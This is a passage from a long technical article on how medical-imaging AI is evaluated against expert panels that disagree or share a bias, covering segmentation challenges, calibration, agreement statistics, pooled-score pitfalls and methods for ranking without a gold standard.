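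This version of CRPS doesn't check the model's own range of volumes. In the earlier example, a model that alternates between A and B always draws 70 pixels, while one that alternates between the shared and combined areas draws 40 or 100, but both have a predicted volume of 70. A good volume score also doesn't mean the probabilities are right, because errors in different places can cancel. *On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation* (2021) found that calibration error puts an upper limit on volume error, but not the reverse.

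### The CURVAS challenges

*Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) reports on a competition in which seven teams outlined the pancreas, liver and kidneys on abdominal CT scans. Three radiologists had annotated 90 scans, of which 20 were given to teams for training and 60 were used in the final test. The organisers measured Dice only where all three radiologists agreed, and scored calibration with the per-rater version of the measure.

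The winning team, MedIG, had the best Dice (0.946) and volume scores, although it had merged the radiologists' outlines with STAPLE before training and did not model their disagreement. BreizhSeg, which modelled uncertainty, had the lowest calibration error but came fourth on Dice (0.926). The organisers found no significant difference among the top three teams on any measure. They conclude that better calibration goes with better results, but found no strong relationship between calibration error and Dice across individual cases.

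The radiologists corrected outlines from a program called TotalSegmentator, following guidelines that one of them had written. This probably reduced their disagreement and may have given them a shared bias. BreizhSeg also built its model on TotalSegmentator, which may explain some of the model's agreement with the radiologists.

The second challenge covered a harder task with direct consequences for surgery. Whether surgeons can remove a pancreatic tumour depends largely on how far it has grown into nearby blood vessels. Riera-Marín, Sikha and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Vascular Invasion*, collected five radiologists' outlines for each of 109 scans and tested six methods on 64 of them. Besides the earlier measures, they compared the model's range of estimates of vessel invasion with the range implied by the five outlines. Lower errors are better, and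 the hard cases are those where pairs of radiologists had a mean Dice score below 0.3:

| Method | Dice, all cases | Portal vein error, all cases | Dice, hard cases | Portal vein error, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreizhSeg | 0.71 | 35.9 | 0.28 | 6.9 |
| MIC DKFZ | 0.66 | 33.5 | 0.23 | 11.1 |
| ROISeg | 0.59 | 33.2 | 0.61 | 44.7 |
| CorpuSeg | 0.59 | 29.1 | 0.54 | 44.7 |
| TwinTrack | 0.56 | 29.0 | 0.61 | 48.8 |
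| OrdSTAPLE | 0.54 | 41.8 | 0.52 | 44.5 |

Over all cases, BreizhSeg had the best Dice score but ranked fourth or fifth on every vessel. TwinTrack ranked fifth on Dice but had the lowest error on four of the five vessels. Most differences between methods on the vessels were not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that a high Dice score doesn't guarantee a good assessment of the vessels.

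The organisers also conclude that methods that model disagreement hold up better in the hard cases, but the evidence is mixed. Dice scores collapsed for BreizhSeg and MIC DKFZ, which both trained on the individual outlines, but not for ROISeg, which trained only on a STAPLE consensus. OrdSTAPLE, the organisers' own method, had the best average rank in the hard cases. That rank was about 2.7 when calculated from the published scores, barely ahead of MIC DKFZ's 2.8, even though MIC DKFZ had a Dice score of 0.23. A tiny outline touches few vessels, so it can score well on invasion if most radiologists saw little contact.

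*TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) describes a method simple enough to add to an existing model. It averages the outputs of three networks, then uses 40 scans with five outlines each to learn what share of radiologists marks the pixels at each output level. If that share is only 0.5 for pixels with an output of 0.8, the method changes 0.8 to 0.5. It never reverses the order of two pixels. The adjustment raised soft Dice from 0.553 to 0.569 and reduced the calibration error from 0.0156 to 0.0147. The drop in calibration error looks tiny partly because most of a scan is obvious background, which dominates the average.

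Kirscher and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each radiologist and averaged the five curves. Soft Dice fell to 0.307. This is puzzling because their derivation implies that the averaged curve should be close to the one fitted to all five radiologists, so the comparison with the unadjusted networks is more informative.

### What three or four experts can show

A small panel gives a rough picture of opinion on any one image. If a profession is evenly split into two schools, four randomly chosen experts will all belong to the same school one time in eight. A panel of four will miss a view held by 20% of the profession 41% of the time, and a panel of three will miss it 51% of the time.

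If the evaluator treats each panel of four as the complete distribution, a model that reproduces the whole profession's split in the example with A and B gets an average GED of 0.075 instead of zero. But on average the small panel adds the same amount to every model's GED, so three or four experts per image are enough to show, over many images, which model is closer to the profession, provided the experts are a fair sample of it. They can't show whether a model has the right distribution for a particular patient.

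The lung nodule collection, the usual benchmark for these models, has further limits. Twelve radiologists drew its outlines. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, sort each image's four outlines by area and assign them to four "virtual" experts. A model that imitates virtual expert 1 therefore learns to draw outlines at one end of the size range rather than to copy a radiologist. The throat-tumour collection, by contrast, kept its four real annotators separate.

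Researchers usually crop the lung scans around the nodule, and every image has at least one outline. *Diffusion Based Ambiguous Image Segmentation* (2025) argues that the task is then closer to deciding whether a nodule is present and drawing one fixed outline. In the second CURVAS challenge, by contrast, the organisers told the four newly recruited radiologists that a tumour was present and dropped 16 scans in which at least one radiologist found none to outline. The results therefore cover only disagreement about where a tumour ends.

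### When reproducing disagreement helps a clinician

A range of outlines is most useful when the differences could change a decision. If a tumour touches a major vein in some plausible outlines but not in others, a surgeon has reason to look again or order another test. A single outline could wrongly suggest that the tumour is inoperable, or miss an invasion of the vein that the surgeon needs to plan for. If every plausible outline leads to the same operation, the extra outlines add little.

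A map of probabilities can show a radiologist which parts of a boundary are doubtful, but not whether two doubtful areas belong to the same reading of the scan. Several complete outlines can show this, and they also give a range of volumes, which matters when a doctor is judging whether a tumour has grown.

A model that reproduces the experts' disagreement perfectly also reproduces their mistakes, as often as they make them. If one radiologist in four overlooks a lesion that the others can see, a model with a GED of zero will leave it out a quarter of the time. A model that always shows the lesion would serve a clinician better, even though its GED would be worse.

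## Does wide disagreement make the test too easy to pass?

All of these tests compare the AI with people who disagree. The more those people disagree, the harder it is to tell a good reader from a bad one, because nobody matches a divided panel very well. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a coin toss.

### An expert and a coin

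They take the panel's majority answer as the reference and assume that another expert would give the same answer with probability p. If three in five experts would say yes, p is 0.6. Over N such cases:

- Expected accuracy = p
- Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Suppose an expert has probability p of giving the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. At p = 0.5, the expert's expected score is the same as a coin's. Over 100 independent cases, the expert's chance of matching the majority on at least 80 is about 0.000016 if p is 0.6 and over 0.99 if p is 0.9. A low score against a divided panel therefore doesn't show poor judgment.

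Now add a careless expert, who answers like the others but reverses a random fifth of the answers:

| Experts who give the majority answer | Expert's accuracy | Careless expert's accuracy | Coin's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an AI works out the majority expert answer in every case but carelessly reverses 20% of its answers. Its rate of agreement with a randomly chosen expert falls by 20 points when the experts all agree, but by only 4 when they split 60 to 40. In general, the loss is the share of reversed answers multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the share of experts in the majority. On 100 cases at p = 0.6, there is even about a 9% chance that coin flips would score at least as well as an expert who always gives the majority answer.

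In practice, evaluators have to estimate p from the panel's own votes. The estimate can be too high, for the same reason that experts score too well against a reference built from their own answers.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, with those of four AI models from 2025 and 2026 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1). The reference was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who had judged whether each image showed each of nine findings. Newer models have since overtaken these four.

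They scored accuracy and F1, which is the Dice score applied to the sets of images that the reader and the reference call positive. These are the results for Gemini 3 on two findings, an enlarged heart and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Finding and panel's vote | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
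| Devices, 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| Devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| Devices, all | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| Enlarged heart, 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart, 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart, all | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |

For support devices, the radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 on unanimous images to 0.72 on the images with the most disagreement, where the four models averaged 0.76. The models' higher score doesn't mean they read difficult images better. The majority had called 58% of those images positive, so a program that always answered yes would have had an F1 of 0.73, also above the radiologists'. The radiologists still had higher accuracy than Gemini 3.

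The coin-toss model predicted the radiologists' scores fairly well. Across the nine findings, their accuracy averaged 63% on the 3–2 images, where the model predicts 60%, and 95% on the unanimous ones.

### How pooling hides a gap

The pooled difference in accuracy is the average of the differences in each group, weighted by the number of cases. The careless expert trails by 20 points on unanimous cases and by 4 on cases split 60 to 40. The pooled shortfall is therefore about 17 points if a fifth of the cases are split, but only about 7 if four-fifths are, even though the expert is no more accurate on either kind of case.

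This barely affects the result for support devices, because only 50 images had a 3–2 vote and the radiologists' pooled lead remained large. Enlarged hearts are a better example of false parity. The pooled F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.66, but on unanimous images they were 0.70 and 0.35. F1 doesn't count images that everyone correctly calls negative, and 145 of the 151 positive images had divided votes. The images with divided votes therefore largely determined the pooled score.

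The gap of 0.35 also looks worse than it is. The unanimous group contained only six enlarged hearts, and the published scores imply that Gemini 3 found four of them and raised 13 false alarms among the other 156 images. Its accuracy was 7 percentage points below the radiologists', about the same gap as in the pooled results.

Claims that a model matches experts often rest on pooled scores. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported expert-level performance on CheXpert, with a mean F1 across five findings of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

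### Why chance correction and soft labels are only partial cures

Because kappa and alpha correct for chance, coin flips score about zero on them. But experts who disagree widely also score close to zero. If yes and no are equally common, an expert who agrees with the majority with probability p has a kappa of 2p − 1, or 0.2 at p = 0.6. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 0.1, so a study could easily fail to distinguish the expert from coin flips.

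*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) shows that human disagreement can set a low bar. A non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.17. Every model agreed with the professional team more closely than the non-expert did, but none agreed with it reliably.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had already found the same pattern with Krippendorff's alpha. They used MNLI, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of sentences, in which five people judged whether one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet:

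| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between the model and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One person differs | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| More divided | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model gave a different answer from all five people on 11% of the items where they agreed with each other, although the pooled figures suggest parity. The comparison on divided items also favours the model, because only the model is scored against the majority.

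Soft labels replace the majority answer with the share of experts who gave each answer. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) found that models rank differently when the evaluation accounts for confidence in the labels, and they recommend evaluating models this way. Stutz and 19 co-authors (2023) found that ignoring disagreement made dermatology models look better than they were.

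Soft labels can still give a good score to a model that gives every case the same answer. Suppose half the cases are unanimous and half are evenly split, and the score is the squared gap between the model's probability and the experts' share. A model that always answers 0.5 is exactly right on the split cases and off by 0.5 on the unanimous ones, so its average score is 0.125. A reader who gets every unanimous case right but commits to yes or no on the split ones also averages 0.125. Soft labels do reward a model that gets the unanimous cases right and answers 0.5 on the split ones, because its average is zero. Elangovan and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that soft labels share the underlying problem, but they didn't test this.

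### Reporting results by level of agreement

The main recommendation is to report results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives in each group. A shortfall on unanimous cases then stays visible no matter how many split cases the dataset contains.

Grouping cases by how much experts disagree requires several independent answers per case and leaves fewer cases in each group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that rate programmers' work. Six people rated how well 400 notes described changes to a program, and they were unanimous on only 34. Using only those 34 made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide.

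The groups are also imprecise when panels are small, since a few experts can all agree by chance even if their profession is divided.

Sorting cases by disagreement can even create a lead for the AI. If evaluators select the cases on which certain raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily agree poorly on them, while the AI's ratings play no part in the selection. He, Shan and colleagues found that on the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the human median was 0.43 higher than the comparable human figure. They then replaced the model with a person and used the two remaining raters' disagreement to select the disputed summaries. The person's lead over the other raters was 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo's lead was 0.26 and 0.30.

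The solution is to sort the cases with one group of raters and measure human agreement with another. On disputed notes about why a programmer had made a change, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, while the alpha among the raters was 0.40. When three raters sorted the notes and three others provided the comparison, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. This design needs at least six raters. The X-ray experiment had eight and also kept the groups separate, since the three comparison radiologists did not sort the images.

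### Controls that ought to fail

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists "assay sensitivity". According to FDA guidance, it matters when a trial aims to show that a new drug is as good as an old one, because the two also look similar if neither works. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a direct check, which is to add a placebo group and see whether the trial can distinguish the old drug from a placebo.

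An AI evaluation can include a random rater and a deliberately weak one to check whether the test is too easy. If either passes, the AI's pass is not evidence of skill. In drug trials, a placebo group can be hard to justify because some patients go without an effective treatment. A weak rater is easier to justify because its answers need not affect anyone's care, and the main burden is the time needed to collect them.

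Random labels are easy to generate, but rejecting them shows only that the test can detect a complete lack of skill. A weak rater could be a student, an outdated model or a copy of an expert's answers with a known share reversed, much like the simulated non-experts in the seizure study. Reversed answers are also easy to produce, and evaluators can vary their number to find the smallest shortfall in skill that the test detects. However, a real beginner probably makes most mistakes on particular kinds of case, so artificial errors may be a poor substitute.

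He, Shan and colleagues build a random rater into their score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, C is the average distance between two people's ratings, D is the average distance between the AI and a person, and R is the expected distance between a random rater and a person:

HCA = sum of w × (R − D) / sum of w × (R − C), where w = R − C, or zero if that is negative

An HCA score of 0 means the AI does as well as a random rater, and 1 means it does as well as the people. Suppose three people rate one item 5, 5 and 5, and another 1, 3 and 5, and a random rater picks each number on the scale equally often. The first item gets a weight of 2. The second gets a weight of zero because the people's ratings are further from each other than the random rater's are from theirs. The zero weight stops disputed items from inflating the score, but it also means HCA doesn't measure how the AI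 handles them.

### More raters and a margin fixed in advance

Extra raters make it easier to tell a real split from an unlucky draw of experts, but they can be expensive. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), separating two models by their average error took at least 25 raters for each of 1,000 items, or 25,000 ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset once the analysis accounted for raters' habits.

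*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) concluded instead that, for machine translation, a fixed budget is better spent on more items than on more ratings of each. But that study was about ranking systems consistently. An evaluator who needs to know which cases divide the experts must have several ratings per case.

Adding raters won't make a divided profession agree, and a panel with consistent ratings may still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two panels. The model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd-workers, although each panel's average rating was statistically reliable.

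The margin needs equal care because the same margin is more lenient when experts disagree more. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a rater can reverse 5% of an expert's answers and still pass when the panel is unanimous, but can reverse 25% when it splits 60 to 40. Margins based on the experts' own variation, like those in the stroke study, can make this worse because they tend to widen as disagreement grows.

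The EMA's existing guideline requires a margin suited to the clinical context and says no rule can cover every situation. For an AI, this means deciding before the test how much error patients could tolerate. This decision requires evidence about outcomes, which is often scarce. A strict margin may also require many more cases.

Evaluators can also set a minimum level of agreement for the expert panel. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) did this when testing two AI judges. The judges' kappa with the experts averaged 0.59 and 0.55, above the 0.48 between experts, and both passed the alternative annotator test. But the experts' alpha was 0.53 on one task and 0.49 on another, below the minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 set beforehand. The report therefore describes the result as alignment with a noisy panel and does not claim superiority. Under such a rule,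 an evaluator risks paying for a whole study without being able to draw a conclusion.

### Does any answer deserve a penalty when experts split?

When experts split evenly between yes and no, it is reasonable to mark neither answer wrong if both are acceptable, as when raters differ over whether a long reply is "helpful". An answer that no expert would accept can still lose marks. A case where every available answer passes provides no evidence of skill, so it shouldn't raise the AI's score.

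The argument fails when the experts disagree because some of them missed something. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 670 cancers found by a screening programme in which two readers examined each mammogram. The readers had disagreed on 57 of them (8.5%). An AI that called all 57 mammograms normal would have agreed with one of the two readers every time and missed 57 cancers. The audit covered only confirmed cancers, so it doesn't show how often a disputed mammogram turned out to be harmless.

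When experts disagree on a case, evaluators should score the AI's decision against a biopsy or later follow-up if one exists. Some other cases may need only more information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians were more likely to disagree when context was missing. For the remaining cases, He, Shan and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately and leaving the decisions to human reviewers.

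## What happens when the experts are biased?

Wide disagreement weakens a test, but an evaluator can at least see it in the experts' answers. A shared bias leaves no such sign. To see why, think of each expert's answer as the sum of four parts:

expert's answer = truth + shared bias + personal bias + scatter

The shared bias is the average lean of the whole panel. Personal bias is how far one expert's habits depart from that average, so the personal biases add up to zero across the panel. Now subtract expert B's answer from expert A's on the same case:

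difference = (A's personal bias − B's personal bias) + (A's scatter − B's scatter)

Both answers contain the truth and the shared bias, so subtracting one answer from the other cancels them. The difference would be the same whether the shared bias was zero or 50 ml. Outlines don't subtract as neatly as volumes, but they behave in much the same way. If every expert draws 2 mm too wide, their outlines still match each other, perhaps slightly better than before, because overlap scores tend to be higher for larger outlines.

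The difference between a machine's judgment and an expert's includes the machine's bias minus the bias the experts share. An unbiased machine therefore looks biased when the experts share a bias, and a machine with the same bias as the panel looks perfect. If the test uses squared distances, even a machine with no scatter passes only if it stays within about one standard deviation of the panel's mean, so an accurate machine fails once the shared bias is larger than that.

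### Three panels

Suppose experts estimate the volume of a tumour, and a machine passes if its estimate differs from theirs, on average, by no more than theirs differ from each other.

| Experts' answers (ml) | Machine's answer (ml) | Mean distance between experts | Mean distance from machine to experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 15 | 10 | 1.3 | 4.0 | Fail |
| 13, 14, 15 | 14 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Pass |
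| 10, 11, 12 | 20 | 1.3 | 9.0 | Fail |
| 10, 11, 12, 30 | 20 | 10.2 | 9.3 | Pass |
| 10, 10, 20, 20 | 15 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Pass |

In the first panel, the true volume is 10 ml and the experts share a bias of 4 ml. The machine that gives the correct answer fails, and the one that is wrong by 4 ml passes. Adding more experts with the same bias would only make the wrong result look more certain.

The second panel has one outlier, the fourth expert, who answers 30 ml. With only the other three experts, a machine passes if it answers between 9.7 and 12.3 ml. Including the fourth changes the accepted range to between 5.6 and 21.8 ml, about six times as wide. It also moves the panel's mean from 11 to 15.8 ml, but the median only from 11 to 11.5 ml.

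The third panel contains two schools of thought, one answering 10 ml and the other 20 ml. A machine that answers 15 ml passes, although no expert gave that answer. The distance to the nearest expert distinguishes this machine from one that sides with a school, because it is 5 ml for the first and zero for the second. The average distance to the experts is 5 ml for both machines, and comparison with the panel's mean doesn't help because the mean is also 15 ml. The compromise could still be right, since 15 ml is the true volume if the two schools err by the same amount in opposite directions.

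### Estimating each expert's bias

A panel's answers do contain information about personal bias. In 2006, Warfield and colleagues presented a model that estimates how far each rater leans and how much each one scatters. Like STAPLE, it alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the raters, but it works with distances instead of yes-or-no labels. Each pixel gets a score equal to its distance from the rater's boundary, with opposite signs inside and outside, so a rater who always draws 2 mm too wide shifts the scores by about 2 mm. The model assumes that

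score = true score + rater's bias + random error

and repeats two steps:

1. Subtract each rater's current bias from their scores, then average the results, giving more weight to raters with less scatter. This average is the estimated truth.
2. Set each rater's bias to the average difference between their scores and the estimated truth. Set their variance to the average squared difference that remains, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the estimated truth.

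Suppose each expert in the first panel has the same bias on every case. An estimated volume of 14 ml with biases of −1, 0 and +1 reproduces their answers exactly, but so does a volume of 10 ml with biases of +3, +4 and +5. The algorithm stays at whichever solution it starts from. If it starts with every bias set to zero, it settles on 14 ml. The estimated biases are therefore relative to the panel and leave out any bias the experts share.

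The model's first test could not expose this problem because its raters had no shared bias. Warfield and colleagues simulated ten raters, five with a bias of +10 units and five with −10, so the biases cancelled out. The model estimated biases of +9.997 and −9.997 and recovered the variances almost as well. If the biases had been +20 and 0, every score would have been 10 units higher. Starting from zero bias and equal variances, the algorithm would again have estimated biases of +10 and −10, and its estimate of the truth would have been 10 units too high.

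Outside information can resolve the question of expert bias. If the evaluator supplies a normal distribution for the true scores, for example from an anatomical atlas, it acts like an additional rater who is assumed to be unbiased, and the estimates are only as accurate as that assumption.

Warfield and colleagues also tried the model on brain tumours that nine people had outlined up to three times each. The estimated outline's Dice scores with the raters varied slightly less than those of a plain average (coefficients of variation of 0.15 and 0.17). They concluded that the plain average represented the true anatomy less well, but the test only compares the two outlines with the raters' outlines. The model is useful mainly for identifying a rater who consistently draws larger or smaller outlines than colleagues do.

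### How large a shared bias can be

Pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, sometimes reveals a shared bias that comparing the experts with each other can't. In *Improving Delineation of True Tumor Volume With Multimodal MRI* (2020), Larkin, Simard and colleagues asked four observers to outline brain tumours in 12 rats on contrast-enhanced MRI scans. The team then sliced and stained the brains to find the tumour cells. The observers agreed well, with a mean IoU of 0.76, and their volumes typically differed by about 14%. But their consensus volume averaged 85 microlitres, 35% below the tumours' average of 131. This shared error was more than twice as large as the disagreement between observers.

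The team also built an automatic method that combined several kinds of MRI measurement. The volumes it outlined averaged 132 microlitres. It found 82% of the tumour, compared with the observers' 61%, but it also marked more healthy tissue as tumour. Its outlines overlapped better with the pathology than with the observers' consensus. A test of agreement with the observers would probably have penalised the method for finding tumour they had missed.

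Physicians show a similar bias when they outline tumours in patients. *Artificial Intelligence Improves the Ability of Physicians to Identify Prostate Cancer Extent* (Mota, Priester and Shubert, 2024) compared ten physicians' outlines of 50 prostate cancers with slides of the prostates that surgeons later removed. The physicians' main instruction was to enclose all the significant cancer, but they enclosed 38% of it on average and all of it in only 1.6% of readings. When the same physicians used an AI program that also drew on biopsy results, they enclosed 97% of the cancer, but they correctly excluded only 72% of the healthy tissue, down from 96%. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the program or have other ties to it, and a single pathologist defined the true boundaries. The finding that physicians enclose too little cancer is still credible, because earlier studies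 also found that MRI makes prostate tumours look too small.

### How bias enters a panel

Experts can share a bias because they learned the same habits or because they look at the same incomplete evidence. Mota and colleagues suggest that incomplete evidence explains the bias in the prostate outlines, since part of a prostate cancer is often invisible on MRI. Han and colleagues give examples of shared habits in their brain tumour study: physicians outline tumours slice by slice, their planning software fills in the slices between, and each institution has its own conventions.

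The choice of experts also affects an AI's score. Han's group scored the same AI on the same scans twice, first against the tumours physician A had marked and then against every tumour that either physician A or physician B had marked. The AI found 94% of the tumours by the first standard and 86% by the second, while its false alarms fell from 0.89 to 0.35 per scan. Dropping experts for disagreeing with the rest can also make a shared bias harder to notice, because the remaining experts agree more closely.

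The AI itself can also bias experts who see its output before they answer. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the treatment area for 15 patients by hand and, two months later, corrected outlines that an AI had drawn. They agreed more closely when correcting the AI's outlines, with the mean Dice score between them rising from 0.78 to 0.89. But for the treatment area and the rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer than the manual ones to a consensus of three clinicians. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, may have influenced the corrections.

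This matters even more if the corrected outlines then serve as the reference for the same AI. Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, kept the two kinds of reference apart when they tested an AI on air spaces in the skull:

| Dice score | Air cells behind the ear | Sphenoid sinus |
|---|---|---|
| AI and outlines that experts corrected | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93–0.94 |
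| AI and outlines that experts drew independently | 0.81 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Two experts working independently | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The AI appears to agree with experts better than they agree with each other on both structures when it is judged by the corrected outlines. When it is judged by the independent outlines, it matches the experts on the air cells but falls clearly short on the sphenoid sinus. The two comparisons used different sets of scans, so differences between the cases may account for some of the gap.

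Experts' personal biases can persist when they correct an AI's draft. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (2026), three people corrected an AI's marks on 16 photographs of the retina, and 90% of the lesions in the final versions came directly from the AI's draft. Two annotators added one haemorrhage between them, while the third added 20, roughly doubling the AI's count. The third annotator had also marked more haemorrhages than colleagues when working without the AI. The high share of accepted marks may mean the draft was good, the annotators trusted it too much, or both.

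*ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics (2025), suggests that radiologists may be accepting an AI's outlines too easily if they spend less time correcting them while the unchanged AI's Dice score with the corrected outlines rises over time. A run of easier cases could produce the same pattern, so an evaluator would still need some outlines from experts who haven't seen the AI's.

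An AI can also learn a bias from the experts who supply its training data. *Evaluating deep learning and radiologist performance in volumetric prostate cancer analysis* (Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues, 2024) tested a program trained on experts' outlines. In 108 patients, the median tumour volume was 2.3 ml on pathology, 2.1 ml in a radiologist's outlines and 0.9 ml in the program's outlines at its default setting. The program's median was 1.4 ml below the pathology median but only 1.2 ml below the radiologist's, so using the radiologist as the standard would understate the program's error. Inherited bias probably explains only part of the shortfall, because the program's outlines were much smaller than the radiologist's and it used fewer types of MRI image.

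Overlap scores can also hide this kind of error. *Integration of prostate-specific membrane antigen-PET and multiparametric MRI* (2025), a review, describes an AI whose outlines were significantly smaller than those of five radiation oncologists, even though its Dice scores with them were similar to their scores with each other. If the oncologists' outlines were also too small, as the physicians' were in Mota's study, the AI's true error was larger than the comparison suggested.

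### A blinded comparison of experts and AI

Han and colleagues used blinding to keep the three physicians' opinions of AI, and of each other, out of the evaluation. For each tumour, the judge saw two outlines in random left-right order and had to choose the better one, with no ties allowed. All three physicians were radiation oncologists. A was a junior attending doctor, B mainly did research, and C was a senior brain specialist. Han and colleagues had trained their program on 301 patients from one hospital and tested it on scans from another collection.

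| Physician whose outline the AI faced | Comparisons in which raters preferred the AI | Estimated chance after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.8% | 55.6% |
| B | 81.2% | 56.0% |
| C | 85.7% | 54.5% |

Physician B had the lowest Dice score against the STAPLE reference but lost to the AI least often.

The adjusted figures come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of outlines a quality score, β:

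chance that raters prefer the AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_AI − β_physician))

A chance of 86.8% corresponds to a gap of 1.88 between the two scores, and 55.6% to a gap of 0.22. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's requirement of one consistent ranking of all four sources and its adjustments for differences between raters and patients. The ranking requirement can't explain much of the drop, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model reproduces each source's overall share of wins. The drop probably comes from the adjustments, or from a penalty the team added to keep the scores from becoming extreme. The figure of about 55% may therefore understate how strongly the physicians preferred the AI's outlines.

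The comparison covered only tumours that the AI and all three physicians had found, so missed tumours and false alarms didn't count. Against the STAPLE reference, the AI raised 0.89 false alarms per scan, more than any of the physicians. It also made a recognisable error on some tumours with dead or fluid-filled centres, marking only the bright rim, and the raters preferred the physicians' outlines in these cases. The method is also slow, since each physician needed about an hour to review the 20 patients.

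Blinding doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. Han and colleagues think the AI did well because it followed changes in brightness around a tumour's edge more closely than a physician has time to. In Larkin's rat study, the tumour extended beyond the edge that observers drew on contrast scans. If the same was true of these patients, the physicians' and the AI's outlines were both too small, and the raters chose the neater one.

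### Repairing the panel

Checking for outliers helps with the second panel, where removing the answer of 30 ml restores a narrow range. But suppose a fourth expert joins the first panel and correctly answers 10 ml. That answer would be the furthest from the others, so an outlier check could remove the only expert who was right. Larkin and colleagues left out of their consensus any part of the image that only one of the four observers had marked. Since the consensus missed 39% of the tumour, some of what they left out was probably tumour. It is safer to report results with and without the outlier, and to find out why that expert disagreed.

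A panel that mixes professions can correct a bias specific to one of them. For *Multidisciplinary Consensus Prostate Contours on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), two radiologists and two radiation oncologists agreed on outlines of the whole prostate for 68 patients from six institutions. The team then tested six AI tools against these outlines, and the tools' median Dice scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Because consensus produces a single outline for each patient, evaluators who want to measure the spread of expert opinion should collect independent outlines first.

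A mixed panel can't correct a bias that comes from the scan. Mota's panel included seven urologists and three radiologists from five institutions, with 2 to 23 years of experience. Before they used the AI, the two professions had almost the same balanced accuracy (68% for urologists and 65% for radiologists), which is the average of the shares of cancer and healthy tissue they classified correctly. Feedback may work better than a mixed panel, since the physicians did markedly better when they outlined the cancers by hand again after using the AI.

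### Ranking methods without a gold standard

Another approach tries to recover the missing truth with statistics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NGSE-Corr*, extended a technique from 2002 called regression without truth. It compares several methods that measure the same quantity in the same patients, and assumes that each method follows a straight line:

measurement = slope × truth + offset + noise

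Each method has its own slope and offset, along with normally distributed noise. The noise can be correlated between methods because they often process the same scan and inherit the same random errors. The earlier technique assumed that these errors were independent. The researchers assume that the unknown true values follow a beta distribution, a flexible type of curve, and set limits on its range in advance. A computer then searches for the slopes, offsets, noise levels and distribution that make the measurements most likely. With three methods, it estimates 16 numbers.

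The technique ranks methods by their noise divided by their slope. Suppose one method has 1 ml of noise but a slope of 0.5, so it registers only half of any real difference between patients. Its ratio is 2 ml. A second method with 1.5 ml of noise and a slope of 1 has a lower ratio, 1.5 ml, so it is more precise.

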